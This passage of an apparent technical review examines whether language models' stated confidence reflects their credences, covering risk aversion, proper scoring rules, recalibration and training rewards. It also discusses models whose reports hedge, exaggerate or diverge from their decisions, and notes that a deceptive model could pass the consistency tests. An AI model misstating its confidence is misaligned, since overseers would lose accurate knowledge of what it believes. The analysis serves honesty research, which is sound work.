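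Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach risk aversion as part of a model's character in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote a "constitution" of 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the formula for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and a target coefficient of 0.01 per dollar. An agent with this coefficient values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it would choose a sure $40 over that gamble. It would still choose a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

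One copy of the model, the teacher, had the constitution in its prompt. A second copy, the student, answered open-ended questions without it, and training moved the student's word probabilities closer to the teacher's. The 960 training questions covered 16 areas, including personal finance and charitable grants. Dhoot and colleagues left choices between two gambles with numerical probabilities out of the training questions so they could use that format as a test.

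Dhoot and colleagues trained two Qwen models and two Gemma models. On the standard menus, the Gemma students came close to their teachers, while the Qwen students improved much less. The researchers also changed the format, for instance by describing probabilities in words or by having the model act through a software tool. In these formats, the best students of the two Qwen models averaged 90% and 95% correct choices, against 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the menus. Gemma models trained directly on the menus did as well as the Gemma students or better.

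The Gemma students' caution also extended strongly to GPU hours (time on the chips that run AI models), and more weakly to lives saved and to a user's money. The weak result for a user's money is partly by design, since under the constitution the model should follow the user's own risk preferences there. All four models also became more inclined to favour immediate reward, an unintended effect.

A high score on the menus does not show that a model has learned the right amount of risk aversion. In one test question, a model with $70,000 can take an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and it loses the $70,000 if the gamble fails. The target agent takes the first gamble. But according to a new calculation, so does every CARA agent with a coefficient above about 0.000024 per dollar, roughly one four-hundredth of the target's.

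Dhoot and colleagues tested the degree of risk aversion with gambles close to the point where the target agent is indifferent. The larger Gemma student answered these without calculating and was too cautious on every one. It had apparently learned to be cautious rather than to apply a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, so using that coefficient to correct its reports would correct them too little.

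### Do models act on the confidence they state?

If a model's stated confidence is its credence, it should help explain what the model does. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models from 2025. Each prompt specified one point for a correct answer, zero for declining to answer, and a penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100 points across prompts. A risk-neutral model should answer only if its credence that the answer is correct is at least the penalty divided by one plus the penalty. That threshold is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

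The models hardly ever declined to answer, whatever the penalty. The table gives results for five of them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. "Fitting decisions" are those a risk-neutral agent would make if its credence equalled the stated confidence. The last two columns give average points, scaled for the size of the penalty, first with the model's own decisions and then with decisions the researchers derived from its stated confidence.

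| Model | Average stated confidence | Fitting decisions | Points, own decisions | Points, derived decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Wang and colleagues take the improvement in the last column as evidence that the models' stated confidence is useful but unused. That evidence is weak because most of the gain comes from declining questions, and a model that declined every question would score zero, better than any of the ten models did even with the derived decisions. The share of fitting decisions is also a poor measure of quality, since a model can raise it by claiming so much confidence that answering always fits.

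Stated confidence barely changed with the penalty either. An honest report should not change, because the size of the penalty doesn't affect the probability that an answer is correct. Wang and colleagues nevertheless count this as a failure to respond to the penalty.

The models' refusal to abstain more likely came from a habit of answering and little attention to the penalty than from risk seeking. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. A model with a credence of 0.67 that answers at a penalty of 100 expects to lose about 32 points. By this report's calculation, only a CARA agent with a θ of −0.4 per point or lower would accept that, yet models from some of the same companies were risk-averse when they chose between portfolios. A credence far above the stated one would also explain the results, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the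 stated number may not be what the model really believes.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised tests that don't assume any particular utility function. They described patients to GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each model for the probability of a condition, such as heart disease or diabetes, and in a separate conversation asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

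The first test checks whether the stated probability captures all the model's information relevant to its decision. If it does, then among patients with the same stated probability, the model's decision should not help predict who has the condition. In all 16 combinations of model and condition, it did help. The extra information was usually modest. Adding the decision reduced the error of a statistical prediction by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama.

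Hedging alone would not produce this result. Suppose a risk-averse model reports 0.825 whenever its credence is 0.9, and gives a different report for each credence. The credence can then be worked out from the report, so the model's decision adds no information. A model could therefore pass the test while misstating every credence. Failing the test suggests that the report has lost information, and recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the failure.

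Random variation may account for part of the loss. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 0.1. If each stated probability is a noisy measure of the model's credence, a decision in another conversation will add some information about that credence, even if the model's reports are not deliberately misleading.

The second test checks whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six, the results fit a weaker version of the pattern, and in one (Llama on fever) decisions shifted in the wrong direction. So these models acted on something related to their stated beliefs, unlike the models that ignored a penalty in the prompt. As Yamin and colleagues point out, passing both tests would show only that some rational agent with those beliefs could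 have behaved the same way. It would not prove that a report is honest, because a sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

In another version of the prompt, they also told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error (the Brier rule). Under this rule, a risk-averse model might start to hedge once it knew about the scoring.

| Model | Standard deviation when repeating the ordinary prompt | Typical difference after announcing the rule |
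|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 |

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, announcing the proper scoring rule changed the reports no more than asking again would. Llama's reports changed a good deal, but the measure squares the differences, so it doesn't show whether they moved toward one half, as risk aversion predicts, or away from it. The prompt also asked for the model's "best probability estimate", which could have discouraged hedging, and the models never received a score. The result suggests that merely naming a proper rule has little effect on stronger models' reports, but we can't infer from it what training on the rule would do.

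### What could count as a model's credence

Calling a report dishonest requires a separate measure of the model's credence. *BAS* lists several candidate measures and notes that they often give different results.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's credence. If a model must answer yes or no, the probability it gives to "yes" could be its credence, assuming that this probability reflects uncertainty about the fact and not about wording or what the user wants to hear. Buchanan and Foster treat the gap between two options' raw scores as a strength of preference, while others would read it as a degree of belief. The number alone doesn't show which reading is right, though the question put to the model can suggest it. Developers of closed models also often hide token probabilities.

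A second method is to sample many answers and count how often they agree. It works for closed models and for longer answers, provided someone can tell when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. It assumes a model varies its answers when it is unsure, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time looks certain.

Agreement also depends on the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random. Suppose a model gives one of two single-token answers 90% of the time at a temperature of 1. It will give that answer 99% of the time at 0.5, and 75% of the time at 2. A risk-averse reporter with θ = 1 and a credence of 0.9 would also state 75% under the logarithmic rule, because the formulas are the same, with the temperature in place of 1 + θ. Someone who picks the wrong temperature will therefore mistake its effect for a risk attitude.

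Internal probes, such as the classifier that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained, read the model's activations instead of its output. Yamin and colleagues object that training a probe requires correct labels from outside the model. The classifier may learn to combine information that the model contains but never uses, in which case its output can be a good forecast without reflecting what the model believes. A probe is more convincing if it works on topics absent from its training, or if changing the activations it reads also changes the model's decisions.

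Choices between bets come closest to the behaviourist idea of a credence. As in Karni's mechanism, a tester could let a model choose between a prize if its answer is correct and a stated chance of the same prize, and vary that chance until the model switches. Curved utility doesn't affect the switching point, but the model has to want the prize, attend to the stated chances, and treat uncertainty about its own answer like a known chance. The models that kept answering at a penalty of 100 show that a model may not attend to the numbers it is given. A tester can at least check that the model switches only once, and that it switches at the same point when the order of the options is reversed.

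Even a perfect method might not find a single credence. Yamin and colleagues asked language models for the probability that a patient had a condition, then for the probability given each possible value of some further fact, such as another symptom. The second set of answers should average to the first when weighted by how likely the model thought each value was. The models' answers typically missed by much more than an ordinary statistical model's did, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do well on this test.

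### Comparing copies of one model

None of the experiments described here measured both a model's risk attitude and the confidence reports it gave after training on a scoring rule. A researcher could do this with the constitutions from Dhoot and colleagues, which include risk-neutral and risk-seeking versions as controls. The researcher would train a copy of the same model on each constitution, then reward every copy's confidence reports with the same quadratic score. Because the copies would start with the same knowledge, a difference between their reports would be evidence of hedging or exaggeration, even if nobody could measure the credences themselves.

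A cautious character might state low confidence because cautious people talk that way, rather than because it is risk-averse. Claims the model considers unlikely would help distinguish these explanations. Under the quadratic score alone, a risk-averse model with θ = 1 should report about 0.175 when its credence is 0.1, while a model that is only imitating a timid speaker would have no reason to report more than 0.1.

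## Whether the corrections would recover a model's credences

Economists' corrections assume that a reporter's credence and risk attitude stay the same while the experimenter measures them or changes the payment, but training can change both. None of the studies described here has tried such a correction on a model whose credences were known, so the evidence comes from recalibration experiments and from theory. Figures in this section without a named source are new calculations.

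### Recalibrating reports on outcomes

One correction needs no theory of the reporter at all. The developer compares a model's past reports with how often it was right, fits a map from one to the other, and applies the map to later reports. Temperature scaling uses a map with a single parameter, T, which divides the log-odds of the report:

logit r′ = logit r / T

Under the logarithmic rule, the log-odds of a CARA reporter's report are the credence's log-odds divided by 1 + θ. Setting T to 1/(1 + θ) therefore recovers the credence exactly. At θ = 1, a T of 0.5 turns a report of 0.75 back into the credence of 0.9.

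But developers choose T to match outcomes, not to undo hedging. Suppose a model with θ = 1 has a credence of 0.9 in each of a set of answers, and only 75% of them are right. It reports 0.75 and looks perfectly calibrated. The best T is therefore 1, and recalibration leaves the report unchanged, even though it is 15 percentage points below the model's credence. The report is good enough for someone who only wants a good forecast, but an overseer who wants to know what the model believes will miss both the overconfidence and the hedging.

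Three quite different models would look the same to the developer. Each is right 75% of the time, and the logarithmic rule applies.

| θ | Credence | Report | Report after recalibration | Report for a known 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

If the log-odds of a model's credences are k times as large as they should be, the best temperature is k/(1 + θ). Outcomes determine this ratio but not k and θ separately. Recalibration recovers the credences only if they were already accurate.

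A temperature can't exactly undo the distortions that the other rewards cause. Under the quadratic rule, the remaining error is small. At θ = 1, a temperature chosen to recover a credence of 0.9 turns the reports for credences of 0.7 and 0.99 into 0.69 and 0.994. The error is much larger when the reward includes a point for a correct answer. A model with θ = 1 then reports a credence of 0.7 as 0.475, and no temperature can move a report across 0.5. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant to the log-odds. A Platt map chosen to recover credences of 0.3 and 0.9 also recovers 0.5 and 0.7 to within 0.01.

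Many language models need that added constant for a simpler reason. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven models on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. In eight of the 22 pairings of model and question set, the model was right less than half the time but nearly always claimed more than 50% confidence. Temperature scaling can't calibrate such a model. On the science questions, it lowered the smallest Gemma 3 model's ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030.

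Isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing step function, does about as well. According to *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), it lowered the ECE of stated confidence in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, in one case from 0.55 to 0.02.

These improvements can provide almost no evidence that the corrections recover a model's credences. In *Knowing the Store* (2026), a logistic map lowered ECE from 0.174 to 0.003 on 588 questions, but always stating the base rate of 5.95% would have given an ECE of zero. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that most methods, though not temperature scaling, cut the error from above 0.4 to below 0.03 by moving reports into a narrow range near the base rate.

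Shen proves that no strictly increasing map, which preserves the order of the reports, can make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After Platt scaling, the largest Gemma 3 model in that study had an expected calibration error of 0.051 on science, but its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 51% of the time.

The fitted corrections also vary from task to task. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen's best temperature was 0.97 on science and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The high temperature on TruthfulQA more likely reflects the model's belief in those misconceptions than curved utility. Attributing the whole correction to curved utility under the logarithmic rule would imply a θ of 0.03 on science and −0.89 on TruthfulQA. Where temperature scaling was feasible, using one temperature for all models and tasks left an average ECE of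 0.157, while using a separate temperature for each combination of model and task left 0.072.

Training a second model to predict correctness doesn't avoid the problem. Damani and colleagues trained a classifier to do this, using answers from a model that had been trained only on correctness. The classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.07 on HotpotQA but 0.24 on unfamiliar datasets, slightly worse than the 0.21 of the model trained to state its own confidence. The ECE of a simpler linear probe rose from 0.10 on HotpotQA to 0.38 on the unfamiliar datasets.

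Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, went further and changed the model's stated confidence. In three small open models, they found one direction in the activations that predicted accuracy and a nearly perpendicular one that predicted stated confidence. They used the first to estimate accuracy, then adjusted activations along the second until stated confidence matched the estimate. This reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The model evidently contains information about its accuracy that its reports don't reflect. But Miao and Ungar found the first direction by fitting it to correct and incorrect answers, so it too estimates a frequency, and the model may never use that information to form a belief.

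A model's stated confidence might be far from its credences. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026), of Google DeepMind, had models answer a question and state their confidence, then later choose whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence usually predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while token probabilities mostly predicted the two about equally well. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the choice but had almost no relation to correctness.

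Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit more than an estimate of correctness. A behaviourist could argue instead that an agent's credence is whatever best explains its choices, so a number that predicts those choices is a good candidate for the credence, even if it tracks the truth poorly. On that view, recalibrating the number on outcomes improves it as a forecast but makes it describe the model less accurately.

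### A correction curve from known chances

A developer could use a correction curve to tell apart the three models in the table. The risk-averse model reports 0.75 for an event with a known 90% chance, so a report of 0.75 about one of its answers implies a credence of 0.9. Since only 75% of those answers are right, the developer would learn that the model is overconfident and also reports less confidence than it has.

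The tester must reward reports about known chances in the same way as reports about answers. Suppose a model with θ = 1 has a credence of 0.9 in an answer but states 0.69, because its reward includes a point for being right. A curve measured with the quadratic score alone would convert 0.69 into 0.77 instead of 0.9. To measure the right curve, the tester must also award a point when the die lands as described.

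In a laboratory, the same payment gives people a reason to hedge in both tasks, but a model's reports on dice depend on its training. If the training included dice questions scored by a proper rule, the model could learn to copy the chance from the question, which earns the highest average score. The curve would then be straight even if the model hedged about its own answers. If the training left dice out, no reward has shaped those reports, and the model may do the arithmetic and report the result.

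A model may also use different internal processes to report its confidence in an answer and to report a known chance, such as that of a die roll. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traced how Gemma 3 27B rates its answer to a trivia question. The model evaluates the answer while reading it, stores the evaluation at the line break after the answer, and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. When the researchers copied the activations at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Nothing suggests that a model needs this stored evaluation to report the chance of rolling 25 or lower on a hundred-sided die. That probability is itself the answer, so a distortion that enters when the model rates its answers would not appear in the curve.

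One such distortion probably comes from earlier training on human preferences. Developers often train a reward model to imitate people's judgments and then use it to score a language model's responses. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) attached random confidence scores to pairs of identical responses. One widely used reward model rated the copy with the higher confidence score above the other 97% of the time when the response was good, and 87% of the time when it was bad. Training on such ratings can lead a language model to exaggerate its confidence without curved utility or a mistaken belief, and the model may do so only when it rates its own work.

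Asking the model to guess would be a closer match than asking it about dice. The tester could say that an urn holds 90 red balls and 10 blue ones, ask the model to name the colour of the next ball, and then ask how confident it is in that answer. The model would then be rating its own answer, in the usual format and with the usual point for being right. A bent curve would be informative, but a straight one would remain ambiguous because the model can still read the number off the question, which it can't do for a fact it half remembers.

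Even a good curve may not work in another format, because a model's risk attitude can change with the format. Dhoot and colleagues tested models that had been trained directly on menus of gambles to choose cautiously. When the researchers removed the menu and let the models divide a budget freely, those models often put all of it on the gamble. A correction based on a curve measured in one format would have had the wrong sign in the other. *DirEAG* (2026), a method for combining several confidence reports on one maths problem, corrects each report because the scale can shift when the prompt asks the model to be more cautious or confident. Further training could also change the curve, so a developer would have to measure it again for each version of the model.

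Inverting a curve also requires reports that vary. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses and mostly used a few high values, whether they were right or wrong. Training Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues reduced its ECE but did not spread its reports out. Its accuracy fell by 39% from an easier to a harder set of maths problems, but its average confidence fell by less than 10%.

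Wang and colleagues explain this persistence by proving that the training signal for each number weakens as the model becomes less likely to state it. A correction can't restore the lost detail. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) points out that a score with four distinct values still has at most four after recalibration.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and replace the confidence stated in each with a target, which is the average of the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the response is right or 0 if it is wrong. They then train on equal numbers of responses for each target. The fine-tuning improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers under five training methods. It would also make a correction curve easier to invert, but the targets are frequencies,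 so the fine-tuning may replace the credences that the curve was supposed to recover.

### Rewards of zero or one

Training can adapt the method of paying people in chances of a prize. The trainer computes the quadratic score S, then gives a reward of 1 with probability S and 0 otherwise. If the reward includes a point for a correct answer, the trainer halves the total to keep it between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the probability. As with a lottery prize, curved utility then gives the model no reason to misreport.

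This still holds when a model cares about its total reward over many questions, if the outcomes are independent. A higher chance of winning on one question makes the model more likely to reach any given total, whatever the shape of the curve. But if one mistaken belief could make a hundred answers wrong at once, the model could again have a reason to insure itself.

This correction adds noise, so distinguishing a report of 0.825 from an honest 0.9 takes about 5,300 samples of each instead of 3,000. If the trainer scores both reports on the same answers, the correction raises the number from 64 to about 2,400, because its random draws add noise that doesn't cancel.

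Binary rewards do not repair group normalisation, the division by the spread of rewards that pushes GRPO's reports toward 0 and 1. Suppose a large group of reports is close to r, all reports face the same outcome, and each gets its own random draw. The standard deviation of a reward that equals 1 with probability S is √(S(1 − S)). Under the quadratic rule, that is

(1 − r)√(r(2 − r)) if the claim is true, and r√(1 − r²) if it is false.

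Dividing the gain and the loss from a slightly higher report by these two numbers gives the report at which they balance:

p/(1 − p) = √( r(2 − r) / (1 − r²) )

At r = 0.8, the right-hand side is 1.63, so a model with a credence of 0.62 reports 0.80. Credences of 0.7 and 0.9 lead to reports of about 0.90 and 0.99. These are large exaggerations, though milder than those from normalising the raw scores, where every credence above one half leads to a report of 1. In principle, a reader could recover the credences by inverting the relation between credence and report.

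The bias depends on group size. In groups of two or three, the rewards have the same spread whenever they differ, so dividing by it adds no bias. A report of 0.80 corresponds to a credence of 0.79 in groups of four and about 0.66 in groups of 32.

Removing the division works here too, as it did for Bereket and Leskovec with the raw scores, because the random draws don't change the average reward.

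A trainer who wanted to keep the division could instead draw one random threshold between 0 and 1 for the whole group and give a reward of 1 to each output that scores above it. The rewards in a group then differ only when the threshold falls between two of its scores, which happens more often when the scores are further apart. This restores the difference in size between gains and losses that normalising the raw scores removes, so the honest report is best again. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would waste a lot of data. For a claim with a 0.7 probability of being true and reports spread from 0.65 to 0.75, about 92% of groups would receive identical rewards and contribute nothing to training.

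### Rewards built on an estimate of θ

Liu and Saona note that paying the amount whose utility equals a proper score works only if the designer knows the reporter's preferences. The table shows what a reporter with a credence of 0.9 would report when the designer's estimate of θ is wrong. An estimate of 0 gives the ordinary quadratic score.

| Designer's estimate | Actual θ = −1 | Actual θ = 0 | Actual θ = 1 | Actual θ = 2 |
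|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Adjusting the reward for a θ of 1 when the reporter is risk-neutral does almost as much damage as making no adjustment when θ is 1. So the adjustment is worth making only with good evidence about θ, and stated confidence alone doesn't provide it. A developer who saw the exaggeration that Leng and colleagues trace to reward models might infer a negative θ and choose payments from the top row. If the model were actually risk-neutral, those payments would replace one distortion with another.

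A more basic objection is that a standard algorithm raises the average reward, so it pushes reports toward the column for θ = 0, whatever the model's initial attitude. With payments designed for θ = 1, enough training would move an honest 0.9 up to 0.96, because the payments would correct for a disposition that training was already reducing.

Inverse-utility rewards make more sense when the curvature is part of the training objective, because the trainer then knows it exactly. For the exponential objective of Jiang and colleagues at their recommended β of 2 (θ = −2), a reward of ½ ln(1 + (e² − 1)S) makes the honest report best, as long as the model's answers to a question vary between samples. No single reward can be right both for this kind of uncertainty and for the kind where the model always gives the same answer. In the second case, the objective adds no curvature of its own but the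 adjusted reward does, so the best report for a credence of 0.9 is 0.80.

### Smaller stakes

Reducing the payment is the easiest correction for a reporter with constant absolute risk aversion, because θ shrinks in proportion to the payment. The table shows the effect on an AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, paid by the quadratic rule.

| Maximum payment | θ | Report for a credence of 0.9 |
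|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| $10 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| $100 | 1 | 0.825 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 0.59 |

So a developer who wants honest forecasts from such an AI should offer it $1 rather than $1,000. The developer doesn't need to know the coefficient precisely, because even if it were five times as large, the report for a $1 prize would be within 0.004 of the credence.

The incentive to be accurate shrinks too. With a $1 prize, reporting 0.82 when its credence is 0.9 costs the AI about two thirds of a cent on average. Curvature no longer distorts the report, but a habit of speaking cautiously or a wish to please the user could easily do so.

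All this concerns payments that the model knows about and values. Scaling down the reward in a training run is different and may have no effect. Group normalisation divides by the spread of the rewards, which removes any common factor. Without that division, the optimiser may still cancel most of the scaling. Adam, a standard method for updating a network's weights, divides each update by a running average of its recent size, so rewards a tenth as large lead to nearly the same changes. And if the model hedges because of what it learned from human text, its hedging never depended on the size of the reward.

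Smaller rewards can preserve hedging when the trainer penalises departures from the starting model, because only the size of the reward relative to the penalty matters. With a penalty weight of 0.05, training raises the probability of an honest report of 0.9, relative to a report of 0.825, by 12%. Dividing the rewards by ten reduces that increase to about 1%, so the model keeps nearly all of its original hedging.

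Rescaling the rewards does help when the objective contains an exponential curve, because dividing them by ten has the same effect on the best report as dividing β by ten. At β = 2, for a model whose answers vary between samples, the best report for a credence of 0.6 would then be 0.61 instead of 0.87. Rescaling doesn't change the best report under conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, because shrinking every reward by the same factor doesn't change which outcomes are worst.
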